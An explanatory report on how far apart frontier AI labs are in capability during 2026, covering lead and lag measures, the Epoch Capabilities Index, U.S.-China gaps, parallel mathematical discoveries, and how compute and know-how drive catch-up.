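# How soon a rival lab would match the first human-level AI, and whether leading labs would share key discoveries

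## What do a lead, a lag and human-level AI mean here?

A few companies, called frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are at or near the highest capability anyone has yet reached. The lab with the most capable model at any given time is the leader, and the labs behind it are followers. Several frontier labs have set out to build human-level AI, and they compete for customers, staff, money and chips. If the leader gets there first, a follower might match it within weeks, within months or not for years. The leader would also have to choose whether to share what it had found, sell it or keep it secret. That choice would affect how long the lead lasts, and a leader would have to consider the size of its lead when deciding how much it could risk sharing.

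The length of the lead matters for safety because safety work takes time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans for dealing with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) largely by how much time each would have. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone might secure one to three. A single company relying on its own lead might have two to nine months, which it would use for safety research before hurriedly handing the work over to AI systems. With a two-year lead, a developer could stop, let outsiders test its methods, and start over if the tests went badly, while a one-month lead might only give it time to finish a round of tests it had already begun.

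Writers disagree about how much time a company's lead will give it, and about how much it needs. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic plans to build a lead and then use it to work on safety, but expects that lead to be less than a month. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than even the American lead over China. If both are right, no company's lead would be long enough on its own to make the risk very small, though it could still reduce the risk.

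Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to building the lead in the first place. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that a careful lab accelerating to gain time for safety later is doing the same thing as a lab accelerating to dominate. However, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

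### Human-level AI and its milestones

Human-level AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This definition is loose, because "nearly all" could leave out one task in ten or one in a thousand, and an AI that matches a competent engineer may fall well short of the best one.

The looseness matters more because models improve unevenly across different kinds of work. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026, so in parts of mathematics models already surpass experts. Running a research programme without people is a different kind of work. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) guessed in April 2026 that if large teams of AI agents replaced every human researcher and engineer at the AI companies, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She would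 not have been greatly surprised to be wrong, and models have improved a good deal since then.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on the definition. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence, another common name for roughly this level of ability, was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. Both dates now look very late, but the 69-year gap between them came from the definition. Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

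Cotra makes the idea precise by asking how a field's output would change without its people or without its machines. Machines reach adequacy when they can make any progress by themselves. They reach parity when removing the machines would slow the field more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. For AI research, Cotra expected about two years between adequacy and parity. Labs only months apart could therefore all reach adequacy before any reached parity. Whether a lab was "first to human-level AI" might then depend more on the threshold chosen than on the lab.

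The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, and three of them recur in the debate about leads:

- The automated coder can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, the test is whether a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI.
- The superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research, including the choice of experiments and the reading of results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would prefer automated researchers working alone to the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
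- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A superhuman AI researcher could arrive well before human-level AI, since an AI might be superb at machine-learning research and still be a poor lawyer. Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it compares AI with the best people rather than with merely skilled ones. A lab that reached it would certainly have human-level AI, and would probably have had it for some time.

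In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all of its forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than a year earlier, the same group's model had predicted a superhuman coder, a less advanced milestone, in 2032. Forecasts that change this much are a weak guide to dates. The order of the milestones is more reliable, and it matters more than the dates for the question of who follows whom.

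It may be hard to tell when a lab has passed one of these milestones. The tests depend on what a company would prefer in a situation it has no reason to create, and no lab will dismiss its researchers to find out. Cotra expects the moment of adequacy to go unnoticed for this reason. A lab may also have passed a milestone with a model that it uses internally but has not released, so rivals could be trying to match a model they cannot observe.

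### Three measures of being behind

Compute means the chips and running time that labs use to train and operate models. A lab divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Diffusion means the spread of techniques from the leading lab to everyone else through published papers, departing staff, products that rivals can study, imitation or theft.

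When people say one lab is "behind" another, they can mean any of three quantities. The capability gap is the difference between the two labs' scores on one scale at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose lab A scores 160 on a test, lab B scores 150, and A has been gaining 2.5 points a month. The capability gap is 10 points. A scored 150 four months ago, so the calendar lag is four months. B has also been gaining 2.5 points a month, half a point from its own research and two points from picking up what A already knows. This second source adds a fifth of the remaining gap to B's score each month.

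Now A halts. B's own research goes on as before, but it has fewer and fewer of A's discoveries left to pick up. After two months B is still 5.9 points short. After four months, when the calendar lag alone would suggest that the labs were level, it is 3.1 points short. B takes about eight months to catch up, twice the calendar lag, because its progress had come mostly from A's discoveries.

The same reasoning appears in real estimates, though so far these compare countries more often than companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan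 (2026), builds a formal model around these figures, in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. For the numbers to fit, diffusion from the leader has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. It follows from the two estimates that went into the model, so it isn't separate evidence for them.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader but puts it six months behind, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. This follower does most of its own research, and it has more chips than the leader had when the leader did the same work.

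A capability gap is hard to convert into time when progress is speeding up. Gan's scale runs from 0 (the automated coder) to 1 (top-expert-dominating AI). At the start of the scenario, the follower's six-month lag amounts to a gap of about 0.06. Near the end, the leader covers the upper half of the scale in about three months. These settings are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show why a short lag late in the race could mean a very large capability gap.

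The right measure of how soon a rival would match the first human-level AI depends on what the leader does next. If the leader keeps going, the right measure is the calendar lag, which is the time between the leader reaching human level and the rival reaching it. By then the leader may be far beyond human level, so the rival would still be behind. If the leader stops at human level to work on safety, the right measure is the catch-up time. Headlines about a lab's "six-month lead" almost always refer to the calendar lag, which is a poor guide to how long that lab could pause without losing its lead.

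None of the three measures shows whether a lead is about to grow or shrink. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study of leads in advanced AI, found two regimes. In one, forces such as diffusion wear away an early lead, and in the other, feedback turns even a modest lead into lasting economic dominance. Compute is one reason two leads of equal length could develop differently. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack puts the American research lead over China at a few months but the compute lead at several years, with the US having about nine times as much compute. A research lead also depends on the leader's security, since Parrack warns that a rival able to steal or distill a model could erase much or all of that lead overnight.

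### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It now has a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation, and Microsoft held about 27% of that company after a restructuring in 2025. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and its shares went on public sale on November 19, 2026 (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, is a public company that Mark Zuckerberg controls, and it has run an AI research lab since 2013.

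The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023; Moonshot AI, a private company founded the same year; and Alibaba, the internet company that makes the Qwen models. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model as of July 2026, and the best open-weight model from any country. In November, Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

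### Two kinds of key discovery

A key discovery is a technique, such as a new training method, that gives its owner a large advance. Some key discoveries make models more capable and others make them safer, and the case for sharing is different for each. If a lab publishes a way to train much stronger models, it gives up part of its lead and speeds up everyone behind it, including developers who may be careless. It gives up much less by publishing a reliable way to detect deception in a model, and it also gains some protection, because an accident at a rival could harm the whole world.

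In practice, safety research and capabilities research overlap. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences in 2017 partly as safety work, and the technique later made chatbots useful enough to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them, since the labs know far more about their own work than any inspector does.

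As a remedy, the group proposes requiring publication instead of classification. Labs would spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A lab that used this compute for capability research would fund that research alone but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. The group also warns that if labs must publish too much, they may keep their best models and methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the published research less informative about the systems that matter most.

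## How far apart are the leading labs today?

In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on public tests, and Google was close to them. In August, the latest month with comparable scores for the other developers, xAI, Meta and the best Chinese developers were five to six months behind. These lags are measured in calendar time, and nearly all of them are based on one index, so their meaning depends on how that index works.

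### From test results to points and months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme) into one score. It is hard to compare models released years apart on a single benchmark, because any benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

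Epoch AI gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, Epoch can place A and C on the same scale although they never took the same test. Epoch's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each definition depends on the other, Epoch estimates capability and difficulty together from all the results.

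For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should get half the marks, a model at 160 should get 88%, and a model at 170 should get 98%. Above that level, models' scores barely differ, so the estimate has to come from harder tests.

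The fit determines only the models' relative positions, so Epoch chose a convenient scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch and more than 50 by the summer of 2026, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, and some of its safety researchers worked on the paper with Epoch, but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

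Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the frontier is rising. The frontier is the highest score that any released model has reached so far. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models and found that it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At this speed, one point corresponds to about 26 days. The frontier for models without this ability rose by only 6 points a year, or one point every two months. The same gap in points can therefore mean very different lags in different years.

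When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If five points still correspond to a doubling, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

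The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against reading much into distances on such a scale, because the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection is stronger against capability gaps than against calendar lags. If Epoch measures a lag by looking up the date on which the leader last had the follower's score, it needs to rank the models correctly but doesn't need the distances between them.

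### How long a lead has lasted

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and no model beat its score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on July 8 that no model since had led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, leading for 98 days, and the 17 models that had led since GPT-4 did so for a median of about seven weeks.

A model typically leads for seven weeks, but a lab can lead for longer because labs often replace their own best model. Epoch AI recalculated the scores in September 2026, and its list of record-setters again has 17 successors to GPT-4, though not quite the same 17. Eight of them were OpenAI models that took the lead from another OpenAI model. For example, OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1, and o3 with o3-pro and then GPT-5. The other nine took the lead from a different lab's model.

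Counting by lab gives these spells at the top:

| Lab | Took the lead | With | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
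| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | o3 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | still leading in mid-August |

The median spell in the lead is 78 days, or about 11 weeks, excluding GPT-4's long run and Anthropic's unfinished one. But the spells varied widely in length. Google held the lead twice, for about two and three weeks. OpenAI had three spells of six or seven months each, and in total it led for 86% of the time between the release of GPT-4 and June 2026.

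A lab can hold the lead for a long time with rivals close behind. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, while the best Anthropic model at the time scored 155.9. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that gap equals five months, but Anthropic took the lead 47 days later. The five-month estimate was too long because the frontier had just risen by more than five points in eleven weeks, which is faster than average. A lab also looks furthest behind just after a rival's release, when its own next model may be nearly finished.

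Epoch counts a change of leader whenever another lab's model scores higher, however small the margin. In the figures behind its July finding, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. The September recalculation changed those scores to 161.7 and 162.5, which put Anthropic in the lead from June 9. The scores changed because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds a model or benchmark, which shifts old scores slightly. Each score's uncertainty range is about six points wide, so the index can't reliably show which of the two models was better. Epoch notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

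### Where the labs stood in August, and since

The table below uses the September data to measure every lab in the same way. It shows how long ago the frontier was last at the level of each lab's best score up to August 13, 2026. Scores within one point of each other count as equal, a rule Epoch uses when it compares the United States with China.

| Lab | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Calendar lag |
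|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | leader | leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | none |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.3 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 months |

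Four labs have exactly the same lag because the frontier moves in jumps. On March 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised it from 156.2 to 158.6, passing all four labs at once. Without the one-point allowance, xAI's lag would grow by a month, to 6.2 months, because Grok 4.6 scores 0.07 points below the model that led before March. So differences of a month between labs in this table mean very little.

The figure for Google is misleading in a different way. Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller models, and the data include no new model from its larger Pro line after February. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) had published a pre-release test of Fable 5.1 on September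 1, so Google matched that model within eight weeks. That single release cut Google's lag from about five months to less than two. Google's researchers had presumably been making steady progress, but that progress appeared in the index only when the model came out.

The order of the top models has kept changing. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. By Mantell and Stewart's October count, Astra was tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 had risen to 166. Because scores change in this way, Argon's 166 in October shouldn't be treated as equal to Astra's earlier 166. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, listed one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as the top two on the index.

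Other tests show the same leading group but different distances within it. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 26, 2026). They thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was an impressive improvement but still overrated.

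The indexes differ more on xAI's position. On the Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 in September, five points behind Fable 5.1. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 scored about five points less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which equals four months of progress at the usual pace.

### Why an eight-point gap became a four-month lag

Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points between January 1 and May 28, 2026, and gave the average lag as four months. These figures seem at first not to match, because at 14 points a year, 8 points should take just under seven months.

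Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counted as catching up. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and looked back for the most recent leader that was not significantly better. It tested this by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results at random, recalculating all the scores, and counting how often the open-weight model came out ahead. Epoch treated the model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the old leader in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it did worse in all the others.

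When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The remaining one-month discrepancy is small enough to need little explanation. The range for the average gap was 7 to 11 points, and at 14 points a year, 7 points equal exactly six months. That rate also assumes steady progress, whereas Epoch counted the actual days between irregular releases.

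At the usual speed, scores rise 4.7 points in four months, so the significance rule in effect ignores about 3.3 points of the follower's 8-point gap. The rule also produces a shorter lag when scores are less certain. With fewer benchmark results, the redraws would vary more, more of the old leaders would pass the 5% test, and the reported lag would shrink without any change in the models. The four-month figure is best read as the time after which one can no longer rule out that an open-weight model has caught up. Six or seven months is a better estimate of how long a follower takes to actually match a leader.

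The lag has probably grown a little. Epoch, using a similar method, found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The lag also varies by field. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### The lag between the United States and China

Chinese labs make most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's lag behind the United States looks much like the lag of open models behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which a Chinese model first matched in May 2024, 14 months after its release. Epoch's estimate of the Chinese lag is longer than its estimate of the open-weight lag, even though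 the two cover many of the same models, partly because it used the one-point allowance and no test of significance for the Chinese comparison.

The data for that estimate end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3. The September 2026 scores show what happened next:

| American record-holder | First Chinese model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months |
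| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 months |

The times generally get shorter, which suggests that Chinese labs gained ground during the first half of 2026. The last figure somewhat overstates their progress, because GPT-5.3 Codex was only about a point better than the model before it, and Kimi K3 passed both on the same day. No Chinese model in the data had passed GPT-5.4 Pro, which was more than five months old by mid-August. A range of five to eight months covers most of these cases. It overlaps with the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months and Wang's estimate of six to nine, both of which are judgements about the countries' labs as a whole.

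In August, a lab's country was a poor guide to its rank on this index. The best model from Moonshot, a Chinese lab, scored about as well as Google's best and slightly better than those of xAI and Meta. Only two American companies were clearly ahead of China.

### What public scores miss

The ECI covers models that outsiders can test, or whose makers have published enough results. The first human-level AI might not meet either condition for some time. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of the open-weight lag may therefore be too short.

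Some such models appear in the public record. Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026 and labelled "unreleased", and an early preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Neither has an ECI score. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an unreleased model called "Model 2", which doesn't appear on the index under that name. Rivals can learn from these disclosures that a stronger model may exist, but without a score they can't measure how far ahead it is.

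Unreleased models can make the measured lag between labs too short or too long. Suppose the leader finishes each model six months before release and the follower finishes each one a month before. If their public releases are two months apart, the real lag is seven months. If the delays are reversed, the follower is three months ahead. The delays cancel out if both labs wait equally long. No lab publishes a regular record of when it finished training each model, so outsiders can't correct for these delays.

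A released model may not stay available. In June 2026, a pause interrupted the deployment of Claude Fable 5 within weeks of its launch. On the seventh day of the pause, *AI 173 AI pauses* put the chance that it would end by July 1 at slightly under one half. The post argued that no filter could reliably separate defensive from offensive programming, so the only sure way to stop misuse would be to remove the model's ability to code. When a company or government causes such a delay, the date when the public can use a model reflects a decision about risk as well as the lab's technical progress.

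Safety filters can also affect the scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system sent requests it flagged as unsafe to an older Claude model, which wrote about 4% of the output. The test measured the product customers would get, so the unfiltered model inside Anthropic may have been slightly better.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks can cause the opposite error, because a model prepared for well-known public tests may score better on them than it performs elsewhere. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and such models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. This would make the followers in the tables above look closer to the leaders than they are. Labs may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch reduces that risk by running its own tests and taking scores from independent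 leaderboards.

A single score can also hide the strengths that matter most. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics. But in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, a gap of roughly two and a half months at the frontier's usual speed. Kan and colleagues likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. A lab that wants AI to speed up its own research might well prefer a model that ranks second overall but is better at software engineering.

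Other choices in building the index also affect the scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an independent reconstruction that uses more benchmarks but leaves out eight that people find easy. It also scores a model separately at each thinking setting, whereas Epoch combines a model's best results into one value. Its scores differ from Epoch's for these reasons. A lab's best result at any price is the right measure of the frontier, but its result at an ordinary setting is a better measure of what its customers can use.

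All of these measurements also concern models that fall short of human-level AI. Epoch gave several leading models realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong reported that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The lags in this section therefore describe how quickly labs have matched one another on the way to human level. They could differ at human level, particularly if current benchmarks hardly test the last missing abilities.

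### The same results from two labs

Mathematics is one of the few areas where outsiders can gauge the labs' unreleased models. A computer can check whether a new proof is correct, so outsiders can judge the result without access to the model that found it. On two occasions in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same major result, once within weeks of each other and once within hours.

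The first was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that the worst-case running time of any method for solving 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released work on October 26 that showed this to be false, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month. According to its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

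The second result, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and it had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost alike, but the theorem is that the permanent has no short method of computation, while the determinant does. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both labs supplied versions for the proof checker Lean.

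These coincidences fit well with the view that the two labs' best internal models are about equally strong. If one lab had been six months ahead in mathematics, it would probably have solved such prominent problems well before the other. Simple copying is also unlikely, because each lab probably had its results before its rival's announcement. Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, and on November 23 the second lab would have had only hours to find a proof, write it up and translate it into Lean.

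However, the announcement dates are weak evidence of when the discoveries were made. Either lab could have had its proof of VP ≠ VNP for weeks and released it on hearing that the other was about to publish. Anthropic has dated its discovery about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but without OpenAI's date we can't tell which lab was first or by how much. A rumour would also have helped a lab that was behind. Most researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a rival that merely heard it was false would have known to look for a fast algorithm.

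Two labs announcing the same major result within a month of each other is weaker evidence that they are equally strong if labs time announcements to match a rival's or rush them out after hearing rumours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a coincidence has a 30% chance if the labs are equal and a 5% chance if they are six months apart. Seeing one would then favour equality by six to one. If reacting to rivals raised the 5% to 20%, the same coincidence would favour equality by only 1.5 to one. A second coincidence between the same two labs adds less evidence than the first, because the same publication habits could explain both.

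Solving the same problem also shows only that both models were good enough to solve it. One might have solved it easily and the other barely, after using far more compute. Two successes in theoretical computer science are also limited evidence of how the labs compare in software engineering, where Lee found their order reversed, or in running a research project from start to finish. Google's absence from both pairs is weak evidence about Google, because it may have worked on other problems or published nothing. The results make it less likely that OpenAI or Anthropic has a hidden lead of many months over the other in mathematics, but a lead of several weeks would be consistent with everything the two companies have announced.

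## Why do followers catch up?

To match a leader, a follower needs enough compute to train an equally strong model and the know-how to use that compute well. It has to buy or rent the compute. It can develop the know-how itself or get much of it from the leader through papers, products, former staff, distillation or theft.

### Buying compute

A lab with money can rent chips within weeks if a cloud company has any to spare. Building a new data centre usually takes a year or more, although xAI had its first large cluster running about four months after starting work on it in 2024. Training the model then takes perhaps three months, in an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Money can help even a newcomer catch up quickly. By August 2026, three years after its founding, xAI was about five months behind the leaders, even though Epoch suspects that its Grok 3 and Grok 4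 models were inefficient for their size.

Chinese labs can't legally buy the best American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how they can get around this by smuggling chips into China or renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Renting is possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access as well, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this account. But Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

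### How much of the frontier is compute?

The most detailed attempt to separate compute from know-how is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

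log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for a score of 50%. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would score 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The company effect captures any consistent advantage one developer has over others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is everything left over.

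Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and 45% among the major developers. Company effects explained 14–34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and shared progress explained 3–10%. The remaining 32–47% was specific to individual models.

Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much extra compute would have raised scores as much as each effect did. Shared progress between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024) was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. The most efficient companies got 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

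These are large factors, yet the researchers attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. To get this figure, they compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and the equation splits the rise as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
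| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. A 61-fold efficiency advantage would add about 1.4 to the log-odds, half of what the extra compute added. But that advantage belongs to Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which was competing for the top score. Meta and OpenAI differed in estimated efficiency by only about a factor of two, which is why the company effect in the table is so small. Companies' private methods can therefore make a large difference to efficiency even if compute drives progress at the frontier. The companies with the most efficient methods mainly used them to improve small models, and the frontier advanced because a few companies spent far more on compute.

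The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, which wasn't at the frontier in 2023 because it came out four months after GPT-4, a much stronger model. This exaggerates how far both scores and compute rose, although it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the share of progress attributed to compute. The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are also outsiders' estimates. With those models excluded, compute was still the main source of progress among the remaining top models.

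The result also explains why a 2025 model beat a 2023 model, not why one lab leads another in the same month. Labs with similar compute can differ only in how well they use it. If two labs had equal compute and one had a secret method as effective as ten times the compute, that method would raise its score from 80% to 90%. The study can't show whether any frontier lab has such an advantage. Its estimate for OpenAI is about a tenfold advantage over small developers, but the margin of error runs from no advantage to several hundredfold.

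A sudden discovery would be especially hard to see in this equation, because each company gets one fixed effect for the whole period. Suppose a company releases ten models, and the last uses a new method worth ten times the compute. The company's average efficiency rises by only about a quarter, and the equation treats the rest of the gain as specific to that last model. If rivals copy the method within months, the equation counts much of the gain as shared progress. The researchers also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. This left out OpenAI's o1, the most important discovery of the period. When they added ten reasoning models back, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute still mattered most.

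### Papers and products

Every competitor can read a published method the day it appears, and published code saves them the work of implementing it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes how Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for training a model across many chips, helped other groups build models like GPT-3. Sid Black of the research collective EleutherAI found the code frustrating to use but very fast. Megatron-LM lowered the level of engineering talent a project needed, but did little to reduce the cost of the chips.

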